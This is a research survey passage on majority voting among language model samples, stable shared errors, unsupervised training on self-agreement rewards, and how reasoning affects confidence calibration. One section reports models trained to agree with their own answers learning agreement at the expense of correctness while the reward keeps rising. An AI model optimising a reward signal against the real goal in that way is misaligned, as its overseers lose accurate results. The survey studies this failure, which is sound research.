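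A vote is more likely to pick the right answer when there are many possible answers, because the right one only needs more votes than any single wrong one. Suppose a model is right 40% of the time. If its mistakes are spread evenly over ten different numbers, each of those gets 6%, and a large vote will be right. If its mistakes are all the same number, that number gets 60% and wins. Wang and colleagues based their method on the hypothesis that faulty rationales lead to more varied answers than sound ones, which is often reasonable for maths problems with numerical answers.

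### Stable errors when a definition is missing

A model's most common answer can also be wrong because its input leaves something out. *When Local Definitions Are Missing* (Wu and Xiao, 2026) studies documents that give familiar words a special meaning. One contract requires a distributor to report unauthorised use of the "Trademarks", and elsewhere limits that word to the names in Exhibit A. When asked whether the distributor must report a confusingly similar name that isn't in the exhibit, GPT-5.6-terra answered correctly only when it was given the definition. Nothing in the reporting clause indicates the narrow meaning, so a careful reader could make the same mistake.

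In a controlled test, models answered multiple-choice questions that used invented vocabularies for a trading desk and a restaurant group, without seeing the definitions. GPT-6-astra got 36.5% of the questions wrong when they depended on a common word with a new meaning, compared with 12.7% for an invented word and 4.2% for a common word with its usual meaning. DeepSeek V4 Flash made more errors, but the three kinds of question ranked in the same order. Familiar words with new meanings may cause more errors than invented words because a model can more easily notice that it lacks the definition of a word it has never seen.

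Wu and Xiao call an error stable if the model gives the same wrong answer every time. On its first attempt, DeepSeek V4 Flash got 229 of 761 questions wrong. When it answered each question ten more times, it repeated the same wrong answer all ten times on 93 of those 229, and a majority vote was still wrong on 142.

They then checked whether the model's own signals could separate its wrong answers from its right ones, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On the redefined words, disagreement among the samples scored 0.56 and stated confidence scored 0.46. The model wrote no explicit rationales in this test, and its answers might have varied more if it had.

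Adding a definition made a large difference, but only if the definition came from the source.

| Text added to the question | Accuracy | Errors fixed | Right answers spoiled |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.9% | | |
| The source's definition | 96.6% | 209 | 6 |
| The model's own explanation of the word | 70.8% | 86 | 79 |

A definition that a model drafted after reading the source did nearly as well as the original, at 94.9%. Whether the writer had seen the source therefore mattered more than whether the writer was a model, since a writer can't recall a meaning that someone made up for a document they haven't read.

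Errors on real contracts were harder to fix. Giving GPT-5.6-terra the contract's own definition raised its accuracy from 78.7% to 84.0%, but 157 of its original 320 errors remained. Some of these may be due to mistakes in the answer key, which a model had drafted. Two other models checked 20 of the contract questions and both agreed with the key on only 13, compared with 18 of 20 for the invented vocabularies.

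### How often the majority is wrong

Wu and Xiao designed their questions to expose stable errors, so their rates don't show how common such errors are elsewhere. In *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, Ding (2026) analysed data from 53 people on a graduate course, who had models answer each standard test question 50 times. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions with four options, GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases. That answer was wrong in 48% of those cases.

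The smaller GPT-4.1 mini was less consistent on the same questions, but its high-agreement answers were wrong less often. It reached 80% agreement in 62% of cases and was wrong in 36% of those. In another comparison, written reasoning lowered mini's error rate among high-agreement answers from 39% to 28%. In a small follow-up on 48 questions, Claude Opus 4.7 reached 80% agreement on 88% of them and was wrong on 36% of those, while the less consistent Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on only 20% of its high-agreement answers.

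Part of this agreement came from the position of an answer rather than its content. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1 mini kept the same majority answer on only 35% of the questions. A system that votes on multiple-choice questions could shuffle the options between runs, so that a preference for one letter isn't mistaken for a preference for one answer. Some of the questions also seem to have faulty answer keys, which would inflate the error rates.

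Even so, higher agreement went with higher accuracy in all twelve combinations of model, prompt and test, with rank correlations between 0.20 and 0.59. A system that stopped sampling once the answers agreed also needed 60% fewer samples, without making more errors.

Better models won't necessarily make voting safer. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) counted errors that stayed the same across 15 samples in Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. Errors that varied between samples became much rarer as the models grew, but stable errors stayed about as common or increased slightly, so they made up a growing share of all errors. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also found that the share of wrong majorities rose sharply on harder tests.

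### Agreement between different models

Polling several models instead of one helps only if they fail on different questions, or at least give different wrong answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote could not identify which one.

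The newest models share errors too. DeepSeek V4 Flash missed 78% of the invented-vocabulary questions that GPT-6-astra missed. Wu and Xiao would have expected 29% if the two models' errors were independent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models agree more often when they are both wrong.

Tan and colleagues found that only 9.6% of Qwen2.5-14B's stable errors were also stable errors of Llama 3.1 70B. This can't be compared directly with the 87%, which covers only models that had already failed, because the 9.6% is a share of all Qwen's stable errors, including on questions that Llama got right. Their questions also had no fixed options, which leaves more ways to be wrong. Disagreement from a different model can often expose an error, but agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right, especially on multiple-choice questions.

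Correlations between pairs of models don't fully determine how often all the models fail together. If three models are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between the errors of any two, all three could be wrong together on a quarter of the questions or on none. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured how often 67 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, failed together. They all failed on 17 of 330 competition maths problems, or 5.2%, so no vote among them could score above 94.8%. Estimating that failure rate from the pairwise correlations gave only 2.1%, although 17 problems is a small number to base a comparison on.

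Errors can also be highly correlated without a shared misconception. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports that the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. But all sensible forecasters miss in the same direction when something unlikely happens, and two forecasters who always say 50% have perfectly correlated errors. The range for people comes from earlier research, so different questions may explain part of the gap.

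### Majority answers as a training reward

Some researchers train a model without an answer key by having it answer each question many times and rewarding every answer that matches the majority. *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (2025) reports that early gains were comparable to those from training on correct answers, but that the models then began to produce answers that agreed with each other at the expense of correctness.

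He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, explain both the gains and the collapse. If p is the probability of the majority answer, a full round of training would change its odds to

p′ / (1 − p′) = e^(1/β) · p / (1 − p)

where β sets how strongly training holds the model to its previous behaviour. Suppose the factor e^(1/β) is 3. An answer with a probability of 60% rises to 82%, then 93%, then 98%. Real training moves only part of the way each time, but in the same direction, and the formula has no term for whether the answer is right.

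In one set of experiments, Qwen3-1.7B-Base was rewarded for agreement among its own answers. For a while, it did at least as well on three maths tests as when it was trained on true answers. Then its accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Most changes to the training settings only made this collapse come earlier or later, and even the most stable combination failed after about 1,000 steps. *From the Inside Out* (2026) describes a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-7B, whose agreement with itself rose much faster than under training on true answers, without a matching gain in accuracy.

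He, Zuo and colleagues trained the model separately on six problems where the reward, which was for confident text rather than agreement, mostly favoured wrong answers. The model still learned to solve two other problems that it had previously got wrong. Growing confidence in old answers doesn't by itself explain this result.

*Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (Wilson, Huang and Huang, 2026) offers an explanation. Each training step adds up the weight changes computed from hundreds of questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. A question's own label accounts for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. If the changes from wrong labels point in unrelated directions, they largely cancel out, while the changes from right labels add up.

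They tested this by corrupting true labels. Randomly flipping up to 30% of the labels left the overall direction of the update intact. When they instead flipped labels by a shared rule based on response length, flipping 20% was enough to turn the update well away from the right direction, and flipping 31% made it point slightly backwards. In the five models they examined, the errors of majority votes were about as scattered as random noise.

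Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base on its own majority answers for 20 steps. Before training, the majority answer was wrong on 66 hard problems outside the training set. After training, it was right on 13 of them, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce. On the full test, the accuracy of single answers rose by 23.7 points, compared with 26.2 points when training used true labels. The accuracy of a vote among 64 answers rose by only 2.6 points, compared with 9.9 points with true labels. So the model mostly learned to give in one try the answers that had previously taken a vote to find.

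These results are compatible with the later collapse, because 20 steps is a short run. The errors of successive steps also leaned slightly in the same direction, so they could add up over a longer run. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) describes several safeguards, such as discarding labels with weak agreement, but the reward still comes from the model's own answers.

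Whether errors scatter depends on the questions. They may scatter across a varied set of maths problems, where the model might make an algebra mistake on one and misread a diagram on another. Errors on redefined words probably don't, since they all come from reading a word in its usual sense. Training a model on its own majority answers to such questions might teach it to ignore the new definitions even more consistently, though nobody seems to have tried this.

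## Whether self-written context improves calibration

A model that trains on its own majority answers becomes more confident in them whether or not they are right. Within a single response, writing a rationale can similarly lead a model to a wrong answer and leave it more confident than before. But a rationale can also raise a doubt that the model would have missed by answering quickly. Researchers have found both effects, partly because they measured confidence in different ways.

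### Measures of calibration

To calculate the expected calibration error (ECE), an experimenter sorts a model's answers into bins by confidence, such as 80–90%. In each bin, the error is the gap between the average confidence and the share of right answers. ECE averages these gaps, giving more weight to bins with more answers:

ECE = Σ (answers in bin / all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

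The Brier score is the average of (p − c)² over individual answers, where p is the confidence in an answer and c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower is better for both measures.

AUROC measures ranking. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, and 0.5 is no better than guessing.

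Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table compares three ways in which it might state its confidence.

| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% every time | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 80% on five answers (four right), 40% on the other five (two right) | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 95% on the six right answers, 85% on the four wrong ones | 0.37 | 0.29 | 1.00 |

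The first row has a perfect ECE, but its confidence doesn't help identify the wrong answers. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) reports a real model that comes close, with an ECE of 0.023 and an AUROC of 0.508. In the third row, confidence perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones, which is what AUROC measures, but anyone who took the 85% literally would be badly misled.

The Brier score penalises both faults, but it also depends on how hard the questions are. A model that is right 95% of the time and always reports 95% confidence would score about 0.05, which is better than every score in the table, even though its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

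ECE also changes with accuracy. If a model's confidence is always 95%, its ECE is 0.35 when 60% of its answers are right and 0.15 when 80% are right. Since reasoning often raises accuracy, it can lower ECE even if the model's confidence is no better at separating right answers from wrong ones.

### Three signals of confidence

Verbalised confidence is a confidence level that the model outputs in words or numbers. It takes little compute and works with any model, but because it is generated text, it depends on what the model has already written.

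Answer-token likelihood is the probability the model assigns to the words of its final answer. For a question x, a rationale z and an answer y, it is P(y | x, z), so it depends on the one rationale the model happened to write.

Agreement is the share of sampled answers that match the most common one. It reflects many possible rationales instead of one, but it requires several runs per question.

After a model writes a rationale, the likelihood it assigns to its final answer can differ greatly from the share of runs that reach that answer. Suppose the model concludes A in six of ten runs and B in the other four, and always states its conclusion just before the final answer. The likelihood of the final answer might then be 99% in every run, because the model only has to repeat a conclusion already in its context, even though only 60% of the runs agree on A.

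### Reasoning models that state their confidence better

*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025) compared six reasoning models with non-reasoning models built on the same base models, all with about 32 billion parameters. Each model reasoned about a question, assessed its confidence, and chose one of ten levels from "Almost no chance" to "Almost certain".

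The reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 combinations of model and question set. That count seems to leave out ECE on the four question sets that require the most reasoning, and including it would add a fourth exception. The paper also prints identical figures for QwQ and for Qwen3's thinking mode, so one set is probably a copying mistake.

On TriviaQA, a set of general knowledge questions, R1-Distill-Qwen had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.042, compared with 0.129 for Qwen2.5-Instruct. Their accuracy was almost the same, at 72.7% and 71.8%, so better answers can't explain the difference. Qwen2.5-Instruct chose one of the top two confidence levels for more than 80% of its answers, while R1-Distill-Qwen used a wider range, though it rarely went below 55%. R1-Distill-Qwen was hardly better at ranking correct answers above wrong ones by confidence, with an AUROC of 0.782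 compared with 0.769.

When the models had to state a number instead of choosing a level, the pattern reversed. On TriviaQA, R1-Distill-Qwen's ECE was 0.184, almost as high as Qwen2.5-Instruct's 0.195, but its AUROC was 0.806 compared with 0.735. Reasoning models ranked their answers better in all eight such comparisons, but on NonambigQA, another set of factual questions, three of the four had a worse ECE, though not always by much. The size and even the direction of the effect on ECE therefore depend on how the experimenter asks for the confidence.

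#### What in the reasoning helps

Yoon and colleagues stopped the models at eleven evenly spaced points in their reasoning, from before the first word to the end, and asked each time for an answer and a confidence level. The reasoning models' calibration improved steadily as they wrote more, although their accuracy changed little. The non-reasoning models' calibration did not improve steadily, and in some cases it got worse.

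The researchers then edited R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning, mostly using GPT-4.1, and had the model answer from the edited text. The table shows the results on TriviaQA.

| Reasoning in the context | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.042 | 0.782 |
| Without the passage about its own confidence | 0.063 | 0.763 |
| Without expressions of doubt | 0.109 | 0.837 |
| Without alternatives and backtracking | 0.161 | 0.734 |
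| None | 0.150 | 0.689 |

Without alternatives and backtracking, the rationale contained only steps that supported the final answer. The model's ECE was then no better than with no reasoning, so the one-sided rationale did not reduce overconfidence, although it improved the ranking somewhat.

However, the edits overlap. In an example from the paper, the version without backtracking also lacks any expressions of doubt. Removing only those expressions produced more than half of the rise in ECE on TriviaQA and just under half on NonambigQA. Words such as "maybe" seem to mainly affect the model's level of confidence. The alternatives seem to matter more for telling right answers from wrong ones, since AUROC fell only when they were missing too.

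Ordinary models, which lack the special training of a reasoning model, also benefited from this style of reasoning. Yoon and colleagues showed three of them a few examples of R1-Distill-Qwen's reasoning and had them reason in the same way. All three improved on every measure on both question sets. GLM-4 improved the most, with its ECE on TriviaQA falling from 0.150 to 0.029.

### Likelihood inflated by the model's own reasoning

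In *The Cost of Reasoning*, Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026) got a less favourable result with models that answer questions about images. They tested Gemma 3 4B, InternVL3-9B and two sizes of Qwen3-VL, with and without a prompt to reason before answering.

The main measure of ranking is the prediction rejection ratio, which is based on how quickly the error rate falls when a system discards its least confident answers first. It is 1 for a perfect ranking, 0 for a random one, and negative for one worse than random. The table shows the results for Qwen3-VL-8B. The self-report is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether it is confident in its answer.

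| Signal | MathVista (maths) | OK-VQA (general knowledge) | MMMU-Pro (expert questions) | Oxford Pets (breeds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood, no reasoning | 0.432 | 0.525 | 0.450 | 0.710 |
| Likelihood, reasoning | 0.219 | 0.241 | 0.123 | 0.231 |
| Agreement, no reasoning | 0.345 | 0.436 | 0.107 | 0.525 |
| Agreement, reasoning | 0.684 | 0.478 | 0.434 | 0.264 |
| Self-report, no reasoning | 0.473 | 0.465 | 0.380 | 0.709 |
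| Self-report, reasoning | 0.557 | 0.441 | 0.409 | 0.314 |

When the models reasoned, likelihood became worse at ranking answers in all 16 combinations of model and question set. Agreement became better at ranking them in the 12 combinations outside Oxford Pets, but worse in the four on that set, where naming the breed requires little reasoning. A version of Qwen3-VL-8B trained to reason showed the same contrast between likelihood and agreement on MathVista. It was more accurate than the ordinary version without reasoning (80.3% compared with 63.6%), but its likelihoods ranked answers almost at random (0.011), while agreement scored 0.767.

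ECE followed a similar pattern. Reasoning made it worse for likelihood in 13 of 16 combinations and better for agreement in all 16.

#### The masking test

Welch and colleagues attribute the decline to what they call implicit answer conditioning. As the reasoning approaches a conclusion, it makes one answer easy to predict, so that answer's likelihood rises whether or not it is right. In one example, a model's reasoning leads to a length of 3 inches when the correct answer is 2, and the likelihood of "3" rises as the reasoning proceeds. This resembles self-delusion, because the model's own conclusion raises the probability as if it were evidence.

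A test of this explanation used 3,900 OK-VQA questions for which Qwen3-VL-8B's reasoning already contained the final answer. Every mention of that answer in the reasoning was masked, and the answer's likelihood was recalculated. The answer stayed the same, so accuracy could not change. The ranking score rose from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 the model had reached without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210.

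So explicit mentions of the answer caused most of the damage on these questions. Other results support this. Likelihood was higher when the reasoning mentioned the answer more often, even among wrong answers, while agreement was almost unrelated to the number of mentions. Long rationales generally went with lower confidence, so length alone doesn't explain the inflation.

Welch and colleagues stress that likelihood rises about equally for right and wrong answers, but an equal increase wouldn't change the ranking. The ranking probably suffers because a probability can't exceed 1. If one answer starts at 90% and another at 50%, and the reasoning takes both to about 99%, the large gap between them disappears, and tiny differences in wording can determine which one ranks higher.

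Reasoning also lowered Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy by about three or four points on OK-VQA and Oxford Pets. The likelihood of a direct answer ranked answers better than any signal taken after the model had reasoned.

#### Text-only models

Likelihood has similar problems in text-only models. Ozaki, Hayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning*, measured it after reasoning in seven models, including gpt-oss, Phi-4 and a model distilled from R1. AUROC was between 0.502 and 0.604, so likelihood barely separated right answers from wrong ones. The main results include no comparison without reasoning, so they don't show how much of the problem reasoning caused.

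They also looked for phrases that accompany high confidence, and found some that a person might read as signs of doubt, such as "answer wait" and "options hmm". When they told the models to avoid the five phrases most strongly linked to high confidence, ECE fell or stayed the same in all seven models. But telling the models to use those phrases also lowered ECE in five of the seven. Because opposite instructions had similar effects, the phrases are unlikely to be the main cause of overconfidence.

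### Longer reasoning

Mei, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning about Uncertainty*, had o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason at low, medium and high effort and state their confidence. On average, more reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, more reasoning raised accuracy only slightly and worsened expected calibration error (ECE).

On questions that a model got wrong at every level of effort, ECE rose by 7 points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude between low and high effort. Accuracy on these questions is zero, so ECE equals average confidence, and the rise means the models became more confident in their wrong answers.

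That result doesn't by itself show that longer reasoning harms calibration, because any rise in confidence looks harmful if only questions with wrong answers are chosen. If o3-mini's confidence also rose by 7 points on the questions it always got right, that rise would be an improvement, and the model would distinguish the two groups as well as before. A fair test would compare the rise in confidence on both groups.

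*Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth, 2025) also reports harm from longer reasoning, but for a different kind of confidence. Its main task uses 300 statements from reports by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC). IPCC scientists labeled each statement with "low", "medium", "high" or "very high" confidence, and the model has to guess the label. A model is overconfident on this task when it overestimates the scientists' confidence, rather than when it trusts its own wrong answer.

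With no reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash guessed 41.7% of the labels correctly. Accuracy peaked at 45.0% with a small reasoning budget, fell to 35.7% at 768 tokens, and returned to 41.7% at the maximum of 24,576. The early gain was only ten statements, so it could easily be chance. Overconfidence rose from 6% without reasoning to 21.3% with a budget of 384 tokens. On a second task, which used expert ratings of cancer risks, overconfidence rose from 15.6% to 35.6%.

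Web search helped far more than reasoning, raising Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy on the climate statements from 48.7% to 89.3%. Lacombe and colleagues see this as evidence that access to information limits the models more than reasoning does. But the IPCC reports are public and the label appears straight after each statement, so the model could have found the answer by searching. The gain therefore shows that looking things up helps, but doesn't show that the models became better at weighing evidence. A much smaller model, with 355 million parameters, reached 53.7% without search, but it had been trained on thousands of labelled statements, which are also outside information.

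### Whether the signal, the task or the length explains the conflict

Much of the disagreement between these studies comes from which confidence signal they used. The best evidence comes from Welch and colleagues, who compared signals on the same models and questions. On MathVista, for example, reasoning halved Qwen3-VL-8B's ranking score when likelihood was the signal and nearly doubled it when agreement was. Yoon and colleagues' favourable results are for verbalised confidence, so both studies can be right.

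However, the signal can't explain why the calibration of verbalised confidence sometimes improves and sometimes gets worse. The type of task seems to matter. Welch and colleagues found that reasoning improved the ECE of the models' self-reports in all eight combinations on maths and expert questions, and worsened it in all four on OK-VQA.

Much of this difference comes from accuracy. Reasoning made all four models less accurate on OK-VQA, and for three of them, ECE rose by about as much as accuracy fell, or slightly more. In the study by Mei and colleagues, more reasoning had the opposite effect on the GPQA science questions, raising accuracy by 10.8 points and lowering ECE by 5.5. If the models were overconfident in every bin, ECE equals average confidence minus accuracy, so their confidence must have risen by about 5.3 points. In that case, their calibration improved because their accuracy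 rose more than their confidence.

A similar link appears when rationales are part of the training data. Zhu and colleagues, who trained LLaMA-2-7B with and without rationales on 18 tasks, found that the changes in accuracy and calibration lay close to a straight line:

improvement in ECE = 0.75 × (change in accuracy) + 0.046

According to this line, calibration improves unless rationales lower the model's accuracy by more than about six points, which is why calibration could improve on some tasks where accuracy fell. The largest gains were on maths and science questions, where average ECE over five tasks fell from 0.506 with answers alone to 0.059 with rationales.

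Part of this relation may come from how Zhu and colleagues measured confidence, which was as agreement among ten samples. If a model gives the same answer all ten times on every question, its confidence is always 100%, and each percentage point of accuracy it gains lowers ECE by one point. A model trained only on answers writes no steps that could vary between samples, so its samples may often agree even when they are wrong.

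R1-Distill-Qwen was much better calibrated than Qwen2.5-Instruct on TriviaQA, though their accuracy was almost the same, so accuracy can't fully explain the differences in calibration. This result also shows that reasoning doesn't always harm calibration on factual questions. The result on SimpleQA was worse, possibly because its questions are much harder and the models had less relevant knowledge to recall.

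The length of the reasoning is a weaker explanation for better calibration. Calibration didn't reliably improve when Yoon and colleagues added "Wait" to the end of a rationale to make the models continue. In the tests by Lacombe and colleagues, accuracy fell and then recovered as the reasoning budget grew. The content of the reasoning seems to matter more than its length, and the experiments with edited reasoning suggest that it should include reasons to doubt the answer.

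Training can also improve a model's reasoning while making its stated confidence almost useless for finding errors. Finlay and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on maths problems and rewarded it only for correct answers. Its accuracy rose from 76.1% to 78.9%, but the AUROC of its stated confidence fell from 0.644 to 0.502, where 0.5 is chance. None of these studies tested a current frontier model, so the balance between these effects may have changed.

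### Using self-written text to correct confidence

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues asked a model for the probability that a proposed answer was true. The model judged better when it first saw several answers it had sampled for the same question. The samples showed which other answers it was likely to give, which it couldn't easily work out in one step.

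#### Looking for flaws in its own reasoning

Mei and colleagues gave a model's earlier reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and asked it for a new confidence level, without letting it change the answer. With a neutral prompt, average expected calibration error rose slightly. When they told the model to look for flaws, calibration improved for o3-mini and DeepSeek R1, especially on SimpleQA, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet became more overconfident.

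Asking a model to look for flaws may simply lower its confidence in every answer. If the model is overconfident, that improves ECE even when confidence falls as much on right answers as on wrong ones. Mei and colleagues can't rule this out because they reported calibration errors but no measure, such as AUROC, of how well confidence ranks right answers above wrong ones.

#### Comparing an answer with self-written alternatives

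A model may treat a claim as true simply because someone asks about it. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025), in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, give the example of a model that hasn't learned when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born. It might assign 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, when asked separately, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990, so at least one figure must be too high.

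Their method, DINCO, uses such contradictions to correct the confidence. The model writes several alternatives to its answer and judges each one separately. If s is the confidence it gives a claim, c₀ is its answer and the other c's are the alternatives, the corrected confidence is

s(c₀) / max(1, s(c₀) + Σ w(c) · s(c))

A small separate model estimates the weight w(c), which is lower for alternatives that repeat one another or don't contradict the answer. If both birth years have full weight, the corrected confidence in 1980 is 0.6 / 1.2 = 50%. Adding a third year with 40% confidence lowers this to 0.6 / 1.6 = 37.5%.

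DINCO then averages this figure with agreement among samples. The table compares the signals on TriviaQA for Qwen3-8B and on SimpleQA for GPT-4.1. Confidence here is the probability that the model answers "yes" when asked whether a claim is right.

| Signal | Qwen3-8B, ECE | Qwen3-8B, AUROC | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence, uncorrected | 0.240 | 0.817 | 0.547 | 0.644 |
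| Confidence, corrected | 0.171 | 0.853 | 0.164 | 0.729 |
| Agreement | 0.236 | 0.785 | 0.220 | 0.750 |
| DINCO | 0.097 | 0.879 | 0.089 | 0.786 |
| Answer-token likelihood | 0.149 | 0.819 | 0.263 | 0.800 |

For Qwen3-8B, even agreement among 100 samples was worse calibrated than DINCO with five samples and five alternatives, so the alternatives added information that repeated answers didn't provide. For GPT-4.1, the likelihood of the answer ranked answers slightly better than DINCO did, though the difference was not statistically significant. Without access to GPT-4.1's token probabilities, DINCO lost much of its advantage, and its AUROC fell to 0.605.

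The model has to judge each alternative separately. If it sees them together, it can simply adjust its confidence figures to add up to 100%, which hides the contradiction that the method relies on.

DINCO works best when a model is unsure and would rate several competing answers as likely. If the model rates a wrong answer as likely and the alternatives as unlikely, DINCO leaves its confidence in the wrong answer high. Agreement between sampled answers fails in the same cases, so averaging the two measures doesn't help.

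#### Confidence before and after reasoning

Before a model reasons, its confidence should be the chance that it will solve the problem. Afterwards, it should be the chance that the answer it has reached is right. For a well-calibrated model, the two are linked:

P(right | x) = average of P(right | x, z, y) over the rationales z and answers y that the model might produce

A well-calibrated model can therefore become more confident after reasoning in some runs and less confident in others, but not more confident on average. This lets us test for inflated confidence without an answer key. If a model's confidence is 60% before reasoning and averages 80% afterward across many separate runs, at least one of those figures must be wrong.

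CALIBER, the training method that Finlay and colleagues propose, has the model state both figures. The training target for the first is the share of the model's attempts at the problem that succeed, and the target for the second is 1 if the current answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The reward for each figure is largest when it matches its target.

On maths problems similar to the training problems, the 7-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 0.028, compared with 0.059 for the best method that used a single confidence figure. Its AUROC of 0.806 was also the highest. A 30-billion-parameter model reached an ECE of 0.022, but two other methods ranked its answers slightly better. The researchers chose the best version of each model using the same problems they scored it on, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic.

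On three other question sets, the smaller model's confidence rose by an average of 4.97 points during reasoning when its answer was right and fell by 3.61 points when it was wrong. These changes would cancel out if 42% of the answers were right. The model's accuracy averaged about 35%, so reasoning doesn't seem to have inflated its confidence overall. The difference between right and wrong answers shows that the self-written reasoning held some information about whether the answer was right.

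Finlay and colleagues tested whether the training targets mattered by swapping them, so that the first figure had to predict a single answer and the second the overall success rate. On the three outside question sets, both models had a higher ECE with the targets swapped. On the maths problems, the smaller model did slightly better after the swap, with an ECE of 0.024 compared with 0.028.

CALIBER depends on an answer key during training, so its gains don't come from the model's own text alone. These gains also carried over only partly to hard factual questions. The smaller model got 5% of the SimpleQA questions right. Its accuracy and ECE imply that its average confidence on them fell from about 77% before training to about 35% afterwards, which is still seven times its accuracy.
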